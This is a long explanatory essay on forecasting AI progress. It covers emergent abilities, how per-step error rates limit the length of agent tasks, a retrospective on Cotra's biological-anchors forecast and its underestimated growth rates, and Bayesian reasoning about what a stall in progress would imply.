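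Evidence from large numbers of models suggests that language models gain abilities gradually. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores did not jump sharply with model size on any of the twelve tests. Gains faded above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. But the models differed in design and training data, so if they gained an ability suddenly at different sizes, the pooled results would still look gradual. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a threshold shared by all models than against sudden change in a single model.

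Some changes during training have little visible effect on loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to produce text in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. Statistics on its vocabulary showed a distinct change from fragments to whole words, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one tiny model and the researchers had to choose what to count. Researchers have found a stronger pattern in grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that produced grokking on factual questions about the real world that require several steps of reasoning. Training loss had levelled off before the improvement, so it could not have shown how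 close the improvement was.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that both sides have misused the word "emergence". In complexity science, a property emerges when a system reorganises so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, just as we can describe a fluid by its pressure and flow without tracking its molecules. The change need not be abrupt. On this view, researchers must find a new mechanism inside the network to establish emergence, because a curve of test scores is not enough. They have begun looking for such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on one widely used list remain unexamined.

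Bengio and colleagues take the middle position that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They say that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Their example is the addition of large numbers, which improved sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Because that improvement came from a new way of using the models, nobody could have predicted it from a graph of training compute. Research since 2023 has therefore established that many apparent jumps result from how models are scored, but whether all of them do is again an open question.

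### The arithmetic of long tasks

The same formula applies when a model carries out a long job instead of writing a long number. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length that a model completes half the time is:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success at each step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
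|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The system in each row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the row above and can handle tasks about ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step turns a tool that fails most of the time on a 100-step job into one that usually succeeds, even though the same gain on a test of single steps looks like the last small improvement of a technology near its limit.

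Under the same formula, raising success on a long task from 10% to 90% requires the error rate at each step to fall about 22-fold, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. A longer task therefore becomes feasible later, but its success rate does not climb more steeply once it starts rising.

Whether this counts as a step in the step model depends on how fast errors fall as training compute grows. If tenfold more compute cuts errors tenfold, success on a long task climbs from 10% to 90% over 1.3 orders of magnitude of compute, which counts as a step. If tenfold more compute only halves errors, the same climb takes 4.5 orders of magnitude, or more than six years if compute grows fivefold a year. Because the probabilities of completing each part of a long task multiply, success on the whole task rises later than success on a single part, but this alone doesn't make the rise sudden.

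### What happens when models carry out long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so failures came from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

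Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best in this group, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per step would give that result, but the model did much better than that on its first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. Larger models lasted many more turns than small ones, although the small ones could usually do a single step just as well.

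To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. A long record with no mistakes reduced accuracy somewhat, and adding mistakes reduced it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate when the record was long and correct, but mistakes in it still reduced their accuracy. The steps here are not independent, because a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, so long tasks are harder than the formula predicts from accuracy on the first step.

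Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained to do this kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also let models work out much longer sums in a single answer. The language model DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100.

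They then measured the longest sum that each leading model of 2025 could complete at least 80% of the time. The last column uses the formula to work out what error rate those lengths imply:

| Model | Steps completed | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

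The best and worst of these models would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points on single steps, but the best completed tasks 18 times as long. A forecaster who saw only short tests would have judged the models equal. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such an artificial task is necessary for long real-world work but does not guarantee it.

The kind of task also matters. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports on 10,664 runs of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. It finds that success declines roughly geometrically with task length, as the formula predicts, but the rate of decline depended almost as much on how the task was built as on the model. Among three of the families of tasks tested, the decline was steepest in one called cipher, where a single wrong edit early on spoils every later step. A single error rate for a model is therefore a simplification,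 and a forecaster needs to know how much damage a typical mistake does in the work people want done.

In real work, an agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes initial errors just as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of programming agents, found in transcripts of failed runs that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The ability to check its work could therefore make a model suddenly more useful even if its accuracy on single steps hardly improved.

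Researchers usually measure the length of real tasks by how long they take a skilled human, as METR does. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. This is the same formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which they succeed half the time. In METR's data, it was only between a sixth and a quarter. Agents failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would suggest, given how many long ones they completed.

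Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would be good news for long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 74% of 7-step tasks, 47% of 69-step tasks and 25% of 693-step tasks. The error rate within each task is constant, but success falls much more slowly than it would if all tasks had the same error rate, because the long tasks that succeed are the easy ones.

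Zhao's remedy is to run each task repeatedly. When a model completes half the tasks of a certain length, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the tasks are equally hard, but half the time if the model always completes some and never completes the others. METR's agents are closer to the second pattern. In an analysis Zhao cites, repeated attempts all succeeded or all failed for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. In METR's older data, Zhao's results for five leading models are evidence against a falling failure rate and may suggest a rising one. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Distinguishing rising failure rates from poorly measured difficulty would require testing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

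### Could a gradual measure warn of a jump?

Suppose that a model makes errors on 10% of steps and that the error rate halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 221 steps |
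| 6 | 0.16% | 86% | 443 steps |

A forecaster who tests the model each year on 50 jobs of 100 steps will probably record no successes in the first two tests. Someone who counts errors at each step can forecast in year 1 that the model will complete about half the jobs in year 4. They get this three-year warning by applying the linear model of progress to the error rate instead of the share of finished jobs. People could similarly have forecast the first flight across the Atlantic from the growing range of aircraft.

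Loss is a less useful guide than the error rate because nobody knows in advance what loss a given job requires. Du and colleagues could locate their thresholds only after models had crossed them. The relationship between loss and ability can also change with the training data. Berti and colleagues describe two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more valuable product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. A linear forecast of loss can therefore be accurate but of little use for predicting when AI will do people's work.

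Sharp gains in usefulness do happen, as the step model predicts, but mostly in particular jobs. Jobs differ in length and tolerance for error, so models become useful for them at different times. As with Moravec's flood, a sudden change across the economy would require many jobs to share about the same threshold. That could happen if models lacked one ability that most jobs need, such as catching mistakes or remembering earlier work. The evidence on emergent abilities does not show such a common threshold, but it comes mainly from short tests, which could easily miss one.

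The amount of warning before a jump depends on its cause. When all-or-nothing scoring causes it, partial credit and larger tests should reveal the improvement early. When training itself changes abruptly, as in the experiments with many random seeds, small models may show a rising chance of success but not which large run will gain the ability. A new method gives the least warning. Forecasters could not have predicted from trends in DeepSeek-V3's errors when its developers would train it to reason in writing, or that the reasoning version would then handle sums more than 25 times as long.

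## What happened when AI training passed the estimates based on the brain?

If AI's ability rises sharply at a particular amount of training compute, a forecaster who knew that amount could use the growth of training runs to predict when the rise would happen. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, didn't know the amount, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) she derived six estimates of it from biology and divided her confidence among them. Training runs have since passed the lowest estimate, which makes a rough test possible.

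Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model might do that without matching people at everything, so this is a slightly easier target than human-level AI.

### Six estimates of the threshold

Each estimate gives the training compute that a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020:

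| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a person's first 32 years, plus an allowance for worse algorithms | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback takes years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
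| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because GPT-3 had already trained on roughly 100 times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime, and because manufactured things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. That brought the median to 10²⁷ FLOP, and giving less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford raised it to 10²⁸.

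For the three horizon anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, H is the length of each piece of experience it learns from, and D is the number of pieces it needs. Cotra set F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's speed, and estimated D from the size of the network, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. H, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one learning to run a company. With 3 × 10¹³ pieces of 32 seconds each, the total is 10³¹ FLOP. If each piece lasts a year instead, the total is a million times larger. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

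The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10,000 FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thought this was probably far too high. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation in training than all these animals' nervous systems performed in one second, so by this standard it should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

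### From thresholds to dates

To estimate dates, Cotra also had to predict how fast training would get cheaper and budgets would grow. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates come to roughly 2.5-fold growth a year, and she expected faster growth before 2025.

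Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In an example from Open Philanthropy's later work, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software.

Taken alone, each anchor is a step model, in which transformative AI becomes possible once effective compute reaches the threshold. Spreading confidence over several anchors turns the steps into a slope. A simplified version puts each anchor's whole weight on its median, starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 and lets effective compute grow 3.6-fold a year:

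| Threshold reached | Year | Chance of transformative AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 25% |
| Genome | 2038 | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 65% |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 80% |
| Evolution | 2052 | 90% |

Cotra gave each anchor a distribution many orders of magnitude wide, which smooths the curve further. She also assumed that growth would slow after 2025, which made her dates later. Her full model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The smooth curve describes her uncertainty about where the threshold is, and AI could still arrive abruptly in each of the cases she averaged.

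Cotra also adjusted for amounts of compute that companies had already reached without producing anything transformative. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, so she set the probability of any threshold below that to zero. She left thresholds above 10²⁷ unchanged. Between the two, she kept a share of the probability that rose with each order of magnitude, reaching half at 10²⁵. Nobody had tried a run of that size, but she reasoned that companies would have spent much more than AlphaStar's cost of about $1 million if they had seen large profits within reach. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's.

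By the same rule, a failure at the lowest threshold should barely change Cotra's forecast, though it would refute a forecast that relied entirely on the lifetime anchor. In the simplified version, passing the lifetime threshold without success removes 5% of the probability. Rescaling the rest raises the probability of the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 32% and the chance that none of the anchors is enough from 10% to 10.5%.

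### The crossing

In the table below, the training compute figures come from Epoch AI's estimates. The last column converts them to 2020 terms by tripling their value for each year since GPT-3, the pace of algorithmic progress in a later review of the forecast:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | In 2020 terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
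| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |

Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times that much. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 are well past 10²⁷ FLOP, but the companies have not published figures to confirm this.

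Cotra's adjusted threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so the last column is the fairer comparison. There, training compute passes the threshold between GPT-4 and Grok-3, or by early 2025 at the latest. That date assumes algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, close to what Cotra assumed, Grok 4's training compute would equal 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, still below the threshold.

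A forecaster who believed in a sharp step at 10²⁴ FLOP would have expected human-level AI within another one or two orders of magnitude, which meant by GPT-4 or soon after. GPT-4 could write code, pass exams and converse on almost any subject, but it scored only 27% on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A forecaster using the linear model would have expected nothing special when training compute passed 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches what happened in 2022 and 2023.

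The adjusted threshold is harder to judge. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled during 2024, at about the time effective compute was approaching 10²⁸. A defender of the lifetime anchor could call this the beginning of the step, but the speed-up coincided with the first reasoning models and was much smaller than the step model predicts.

The AGI scores give a rough estimate of k, the steepness in the step model's formula. GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's training compute, and with 29 months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, its effective compute was 45 times GPT-4's. With a sharp step (k = 2), that gain would have raised the score from GPT-4's 27% to 99.9%, and with a nearly straight climb (k = 0.2), to 44%. GPT-5 scored 57%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.34. At that steepness, raising ability from 10% to 90% takes an increase in effective compute of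 nearly six orders of magnitude.

Two scores are too few to test whether the curve has this shape. If only training compute counts, the same scores give a k of 1.1, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes less than two orders of magnitude and looks much more like a step. Ability therefore rises more sharply when plotted against training compute alone than against effective compute, which also includes improvements in algorithms.

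### Is the threshold simply higher?

Cotra never thought that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, and she gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% weight even after multiplying it by 1,000. A network has to acquire in training some things that people are born with, such as a readiness to recognise faces and learn languages. Networks also learn less from each example. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota on 200. Today's language models need far more text than a person does. This is good independent evidence that algorithms learned, and still learn, less efficiently than the brain.

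This defence is weak because anyone can use it after every failure. Machines reached Moravec's threshold, which was a computing speed, but human-level AI did not follow. A lifetime of computation at that speed was not enough either, and a believer could keep raising the threshold. Cotra's version is better because she published her probability weights in advance. Under her rule, a failure at 10²⁹ effective compute should remove at least half of the lifetime anchor's remaining probability, because its median was 10²⁸. If larger runs also fail, the rule would remove the short-horizon anchor's 20%, then the genome anchor's 10%, and so on.

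The size of the allowance for worse algorithms is harder to defend. Cotra judged how far machines lag behind nature partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, pointed out that these comparisons have little to do with how good learning algorithms were in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Scott Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's whole forecast depends on how much compute was necessary with the algorithms of one particular year, so an allowance that could apply to any year is a poor basis for it.

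Alexander thinks experience has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. When he wrote this in February 2026, the longest tasks models could do took people nearly a day. In November, METR reported that public models had reached tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

But Cotra's horizon length concerns the experience a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do. She allowed that training on short pieces, mainly by predicting what comes next, might teach skills that carry over to long tasks. That is roughly what happened with language models, so their success on day-long tasks fits the short-horizon anchor fairly well. The anchor's threshold of 10³¹ FLOP is also about 100 times Grok 4's effective compute, so the failure of smaller training runs to transform the world is little evidence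 against it.

### The error in the growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asks why Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late when so much of it was right. Cotra correctly expected computing power to drive progress, and her estimates of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Alexander identified the forecast's main error from a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on a revised version of the model.

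Tom Davidson had made that revision at Open Philanthropy in 2023, adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then compared the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years:

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
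| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is the ratio of the other two figures in its column.) Training compute alone grew as fast as Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow from hardware, spending and algorithms combined. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. The rest comes mostly from longer training runs, which neither of them had included. With Crox's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

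Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. The amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far below a tripling. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the savings, while harder tasks at the frontier left much more to gain.

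The simplified table shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute reaches the lifetime threshold in late 2024, the short-horizon threshold in 2027, the medium-horizon threshold in 2031 and the evolution threshold in 2037. The median moves from 2040 to 2031, close to the date from Crox's numbers, with the thresholds unchanged. The time between the first and last thresholds shrinks from 23 years to 13. At tenfold growth a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in a threshold changes its forecast date by only three years.

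The new rate is uncertain too, since estimates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. AI training reaches the medium-horizon threshold in 2033 if algorithms improve twofold a year, and in 2029 if they improve fivefold. All these dates also assume that computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Crox's result shows that Cotra's method would have given a much earlier date with better inputs, but no one can confirm that date before 2030.

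Some critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the forecast was mostly an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that its figure for algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research objected that Cotra had treated key growth rates as fixed numbers. If she had given them ranges, as she did for the thresholds, early dates would have been more likely.

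Other forecasters did not do better at the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar put predictions from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model, it gave only about a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 20% by 2050, even though the participants expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Two years after her original forecast, Cotra (2022) reviewed it and moved her median earlier, to about 2040.

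### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing what one consumes is almost no help in predicting what the other will need. For example, nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought counting FLOP was the same mistake, one that Moravec had already made.

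Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 could not have built a working airplane by using more of what was then available, and no multiplier on the methods of 1900 would have accounted for the advances made by 1920. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. So he thought AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median, whether through existing methods or new ones.

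Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. She had treated scaling up 2020 methods as one route to AI whose cost she could estimate, without claiming that developers would take it. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method as a way to set limits on the date, arguing that if brute force would be affordable by the 2050s, cleverer methods should produce AI earlier. The forecast still holds as a limit on how late AI will arrive, but it looks bad as a limit on how early, because it gave less than a 10% chance of AI by dates that many forecasters now give about even odds.

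Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but Alexander thinks he was wrong about the reason, because AI has advanced mainly through larger training runs and steady improvements to known methods, without the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind.

Reasoning models make this less clear. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have expected a weaker model. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over the dozen or so orders of magnitude in Cotra's calculation. But a few such changes, each worth a year or two, would matter a lot to a forecast whose median is only four years away.

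Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors themselves has hardly been tested, because the part of the model that failed was the growth rate. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely change Cotra's result, since the high and low ones cancel out. Biology contributes even less than that suggests. A forecaster could ignore the individual anchors, spread a 90% probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and keep 10% for anything higher. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, the median would be 2032, a year later than with Cotra's weights. Biology affects that result only by setting the two ends of the range, and Yudkowsky argues that nothing about brains or evolution guarantees that the threshold lies between them.

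## What should a forecaster conclude if AI stops improving visibly?

A forecaster who trusts a range such as 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP still doesn't know where in it the threshold lies. Suppose effective compute keeps growing through the range but AI stops improving for several years. Whether this ability stall should make the forecaster expect human-level AI sooner or later depends on what they believed before it began.

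Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising such beliefs. The forecaster multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how likely the observed outcome would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

### A threshold in a known range

In this illustrative example, the threshold for human-level AI is equally likely to lie in any of the twelve orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Training runs grow by one order of magnitude a year and have reached 10²⁷ FLOP without producing human-level AI. That rules out the first three orders of magnitude and leaves nine.

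The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet:

hazard rate = orders of magnitude added per year / orders of magnitude left

The hazard rate starts at 1/9, or 11%. After three more years without success, six orders of magnitude are left and the hazard rate is 1/6, or 17%. The median wait falls from 4.5 years to 3, but three years have passed, so the median date is now six years after the starting point, 1.5 years later than the forecaster first thought. In this example, a stall means that AI is closer than it was when the stall began, but will probably arrive later than originally forecast.

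People find this combination hard to accept. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, study searches that may fail, such as waiting for a bus that might never come. The chance that the next step succeeds can rise even as the chance that the whole search succeeds falls. To add this to the example, let the forecaster reserve 10% for the possibility that even 10³⁶ FLOP is not enough, and divide the other 90% evenly among the nine remaining orders of magnitude:

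| Years without success | Chance of AI in the next year | Chance of AI anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 86% |
| 6 | 25% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Because the range has an upper limit, the chance for the next year keeps rising until the range runs out. Similarly, someone who knows that a bus comes every twenty minutes should grow more confident with each minute of waiting that it is about to arrive. But if they aren't sure that the route still exists, they should doubt after a long enough wait that the bus is coming at all.

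### Laplace's rule

Without an upper limit, a stall has the opposite effect. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered events that have the same chance of happening in every trial, when nobody knows what that chance is. He treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, his rule gives:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (n + 2)

If each year is a trial and the first n have failed, the chance that the next m years also fail is (n + 1) / (n + 1 + m). This equals one half when m is n + 1, so the median further wait is n + 1 years. The median wait grows with each failure because each one is evidence that the unknown yearly chance of success is small.

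In the example, growth from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP took three years at one order of magnitude a year. Laplace's rule therefore starts with three failures:

| Further years without success | Known range: next year | Known range: median wait | Laplace: next year | Laplace: median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 4.5 years | 20% | 4 years |
| 3 | 17% | 3 years | 13% | 7 years |
| 6 | 33% | 1.5 years | 9% | 10 years |

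The two forecasts start with almost the same median date. After three years without visible progress, the forecaster with a known range moves that date back by 1.5 years, and the one using Laplace's rule moves it back by six. A forecaster who knew the yearly chance exactly would learn nothing from the stall and would move the date back by three years because three years had passed. One who knew the exact threshold and saw that training runs had not reached it would not move the date.

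### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, who later revised Cotra's forecast, turned Laplace's rule into a more careful method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort had gone into the field and that human-level AI had not arrived. By 2020, 64 years had passed without success, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

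Davidson thinks the rule is far too optimistic. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance for the first trial by looking at comparable projects. The rule then becomes:

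chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance for the first trial, n is the number of failures, and v sets how slowly failures lower the chance. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson keeps v at 1 and prefers N = 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000. One comparison is a list of 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years.

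If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 (N = 300), 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. This gives about a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Three more flat years would lower the yearly chance to 1 in 367, so a short stall would barely change the forecast. This forecaster expects a long wait mainly because of their starting estimate, rather than the decades of failure.

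By Davidson's calculations, past failure alone cannot justify putting the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5%, though people often argue that AI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. Anyone with a lower figure must have expected, before the work began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Failure should change the estimates of people who expected quick success much more. For example, someone in 1956 might have given a 20% chance that human-level AI was impossible. After 64 years of failure, that 20% rises to 23% if they thought the first year had a 1 in 300 chance of success, assuming AI was possible, and to 67% if they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance.

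The results also depend on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 is 4% if trials are years, 8% if they are increases in total research effort, and 15% if they are increases in the computation used for the largest training run. If trials are increases in training computation, an ability stall counts as many failures because that computation keeps growing, while an input stall counts as hardly any. Davidson combined all three approaches, allowed a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

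One unrealistic feature of the simple model is that the chance of success is highest in the first year. Davidson therefore tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years, these versions agree with the simple one to within a factor of two. Someone who knows only that AI has not arrived can't tell how many steps remain.

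The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. That was a reasonable exercise in 2021, but it makes the 8% a poor forecast in late 2026, when that evidence is plentiful. The method also works badly when there is an upper limit on how much computation AI might need. In Davidson's example, a forecaster is sure that AI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs less than 10⁴⁰. The formula would put more than half of the probability below 10²³, whereas an even spread over the orders of magnitude reaches 50% at about 10³¹. Davidson recommends the even spread in such cases.

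Whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a stall therefore depends on whether the forecaster believes in an upper limit. Cotra's evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the best-known candidate. If it is a limit, each order of magnitude that fails to produce AI makes the next more likely to succeed. If Yudkowsky is right that evolution's computation has no bearing on what machines need, Laplace's rule better predicts the direction of the change, though Davidson's version better predicts its size.

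### Comparing the step model with its rivals

So far the forecaster has assumed that the step model is right, but a stall also changes how likely that is. Suppose, again for illustration, that the forecaster gives the linear model a 50% chance and the step model 25%. The other 25% goes to a dead end, in which present methods have reached their limit and more computing power will not help.

Under the linear model, three flat years are very surprising, with a chance of only 5%. Under the step model with nine orders of magnitude left, the chance of getting through three of them without reaching the threshold is 6/9, or 67%. Under a dead end, flat years are certain. Bayes' rule then gives:

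| Model | Before the stall | Chance of three flat years | Product | After the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Step | 25% | 67% | 16.7% | 38% |
| Dead end | 25% | 100% | 25% | 57% |

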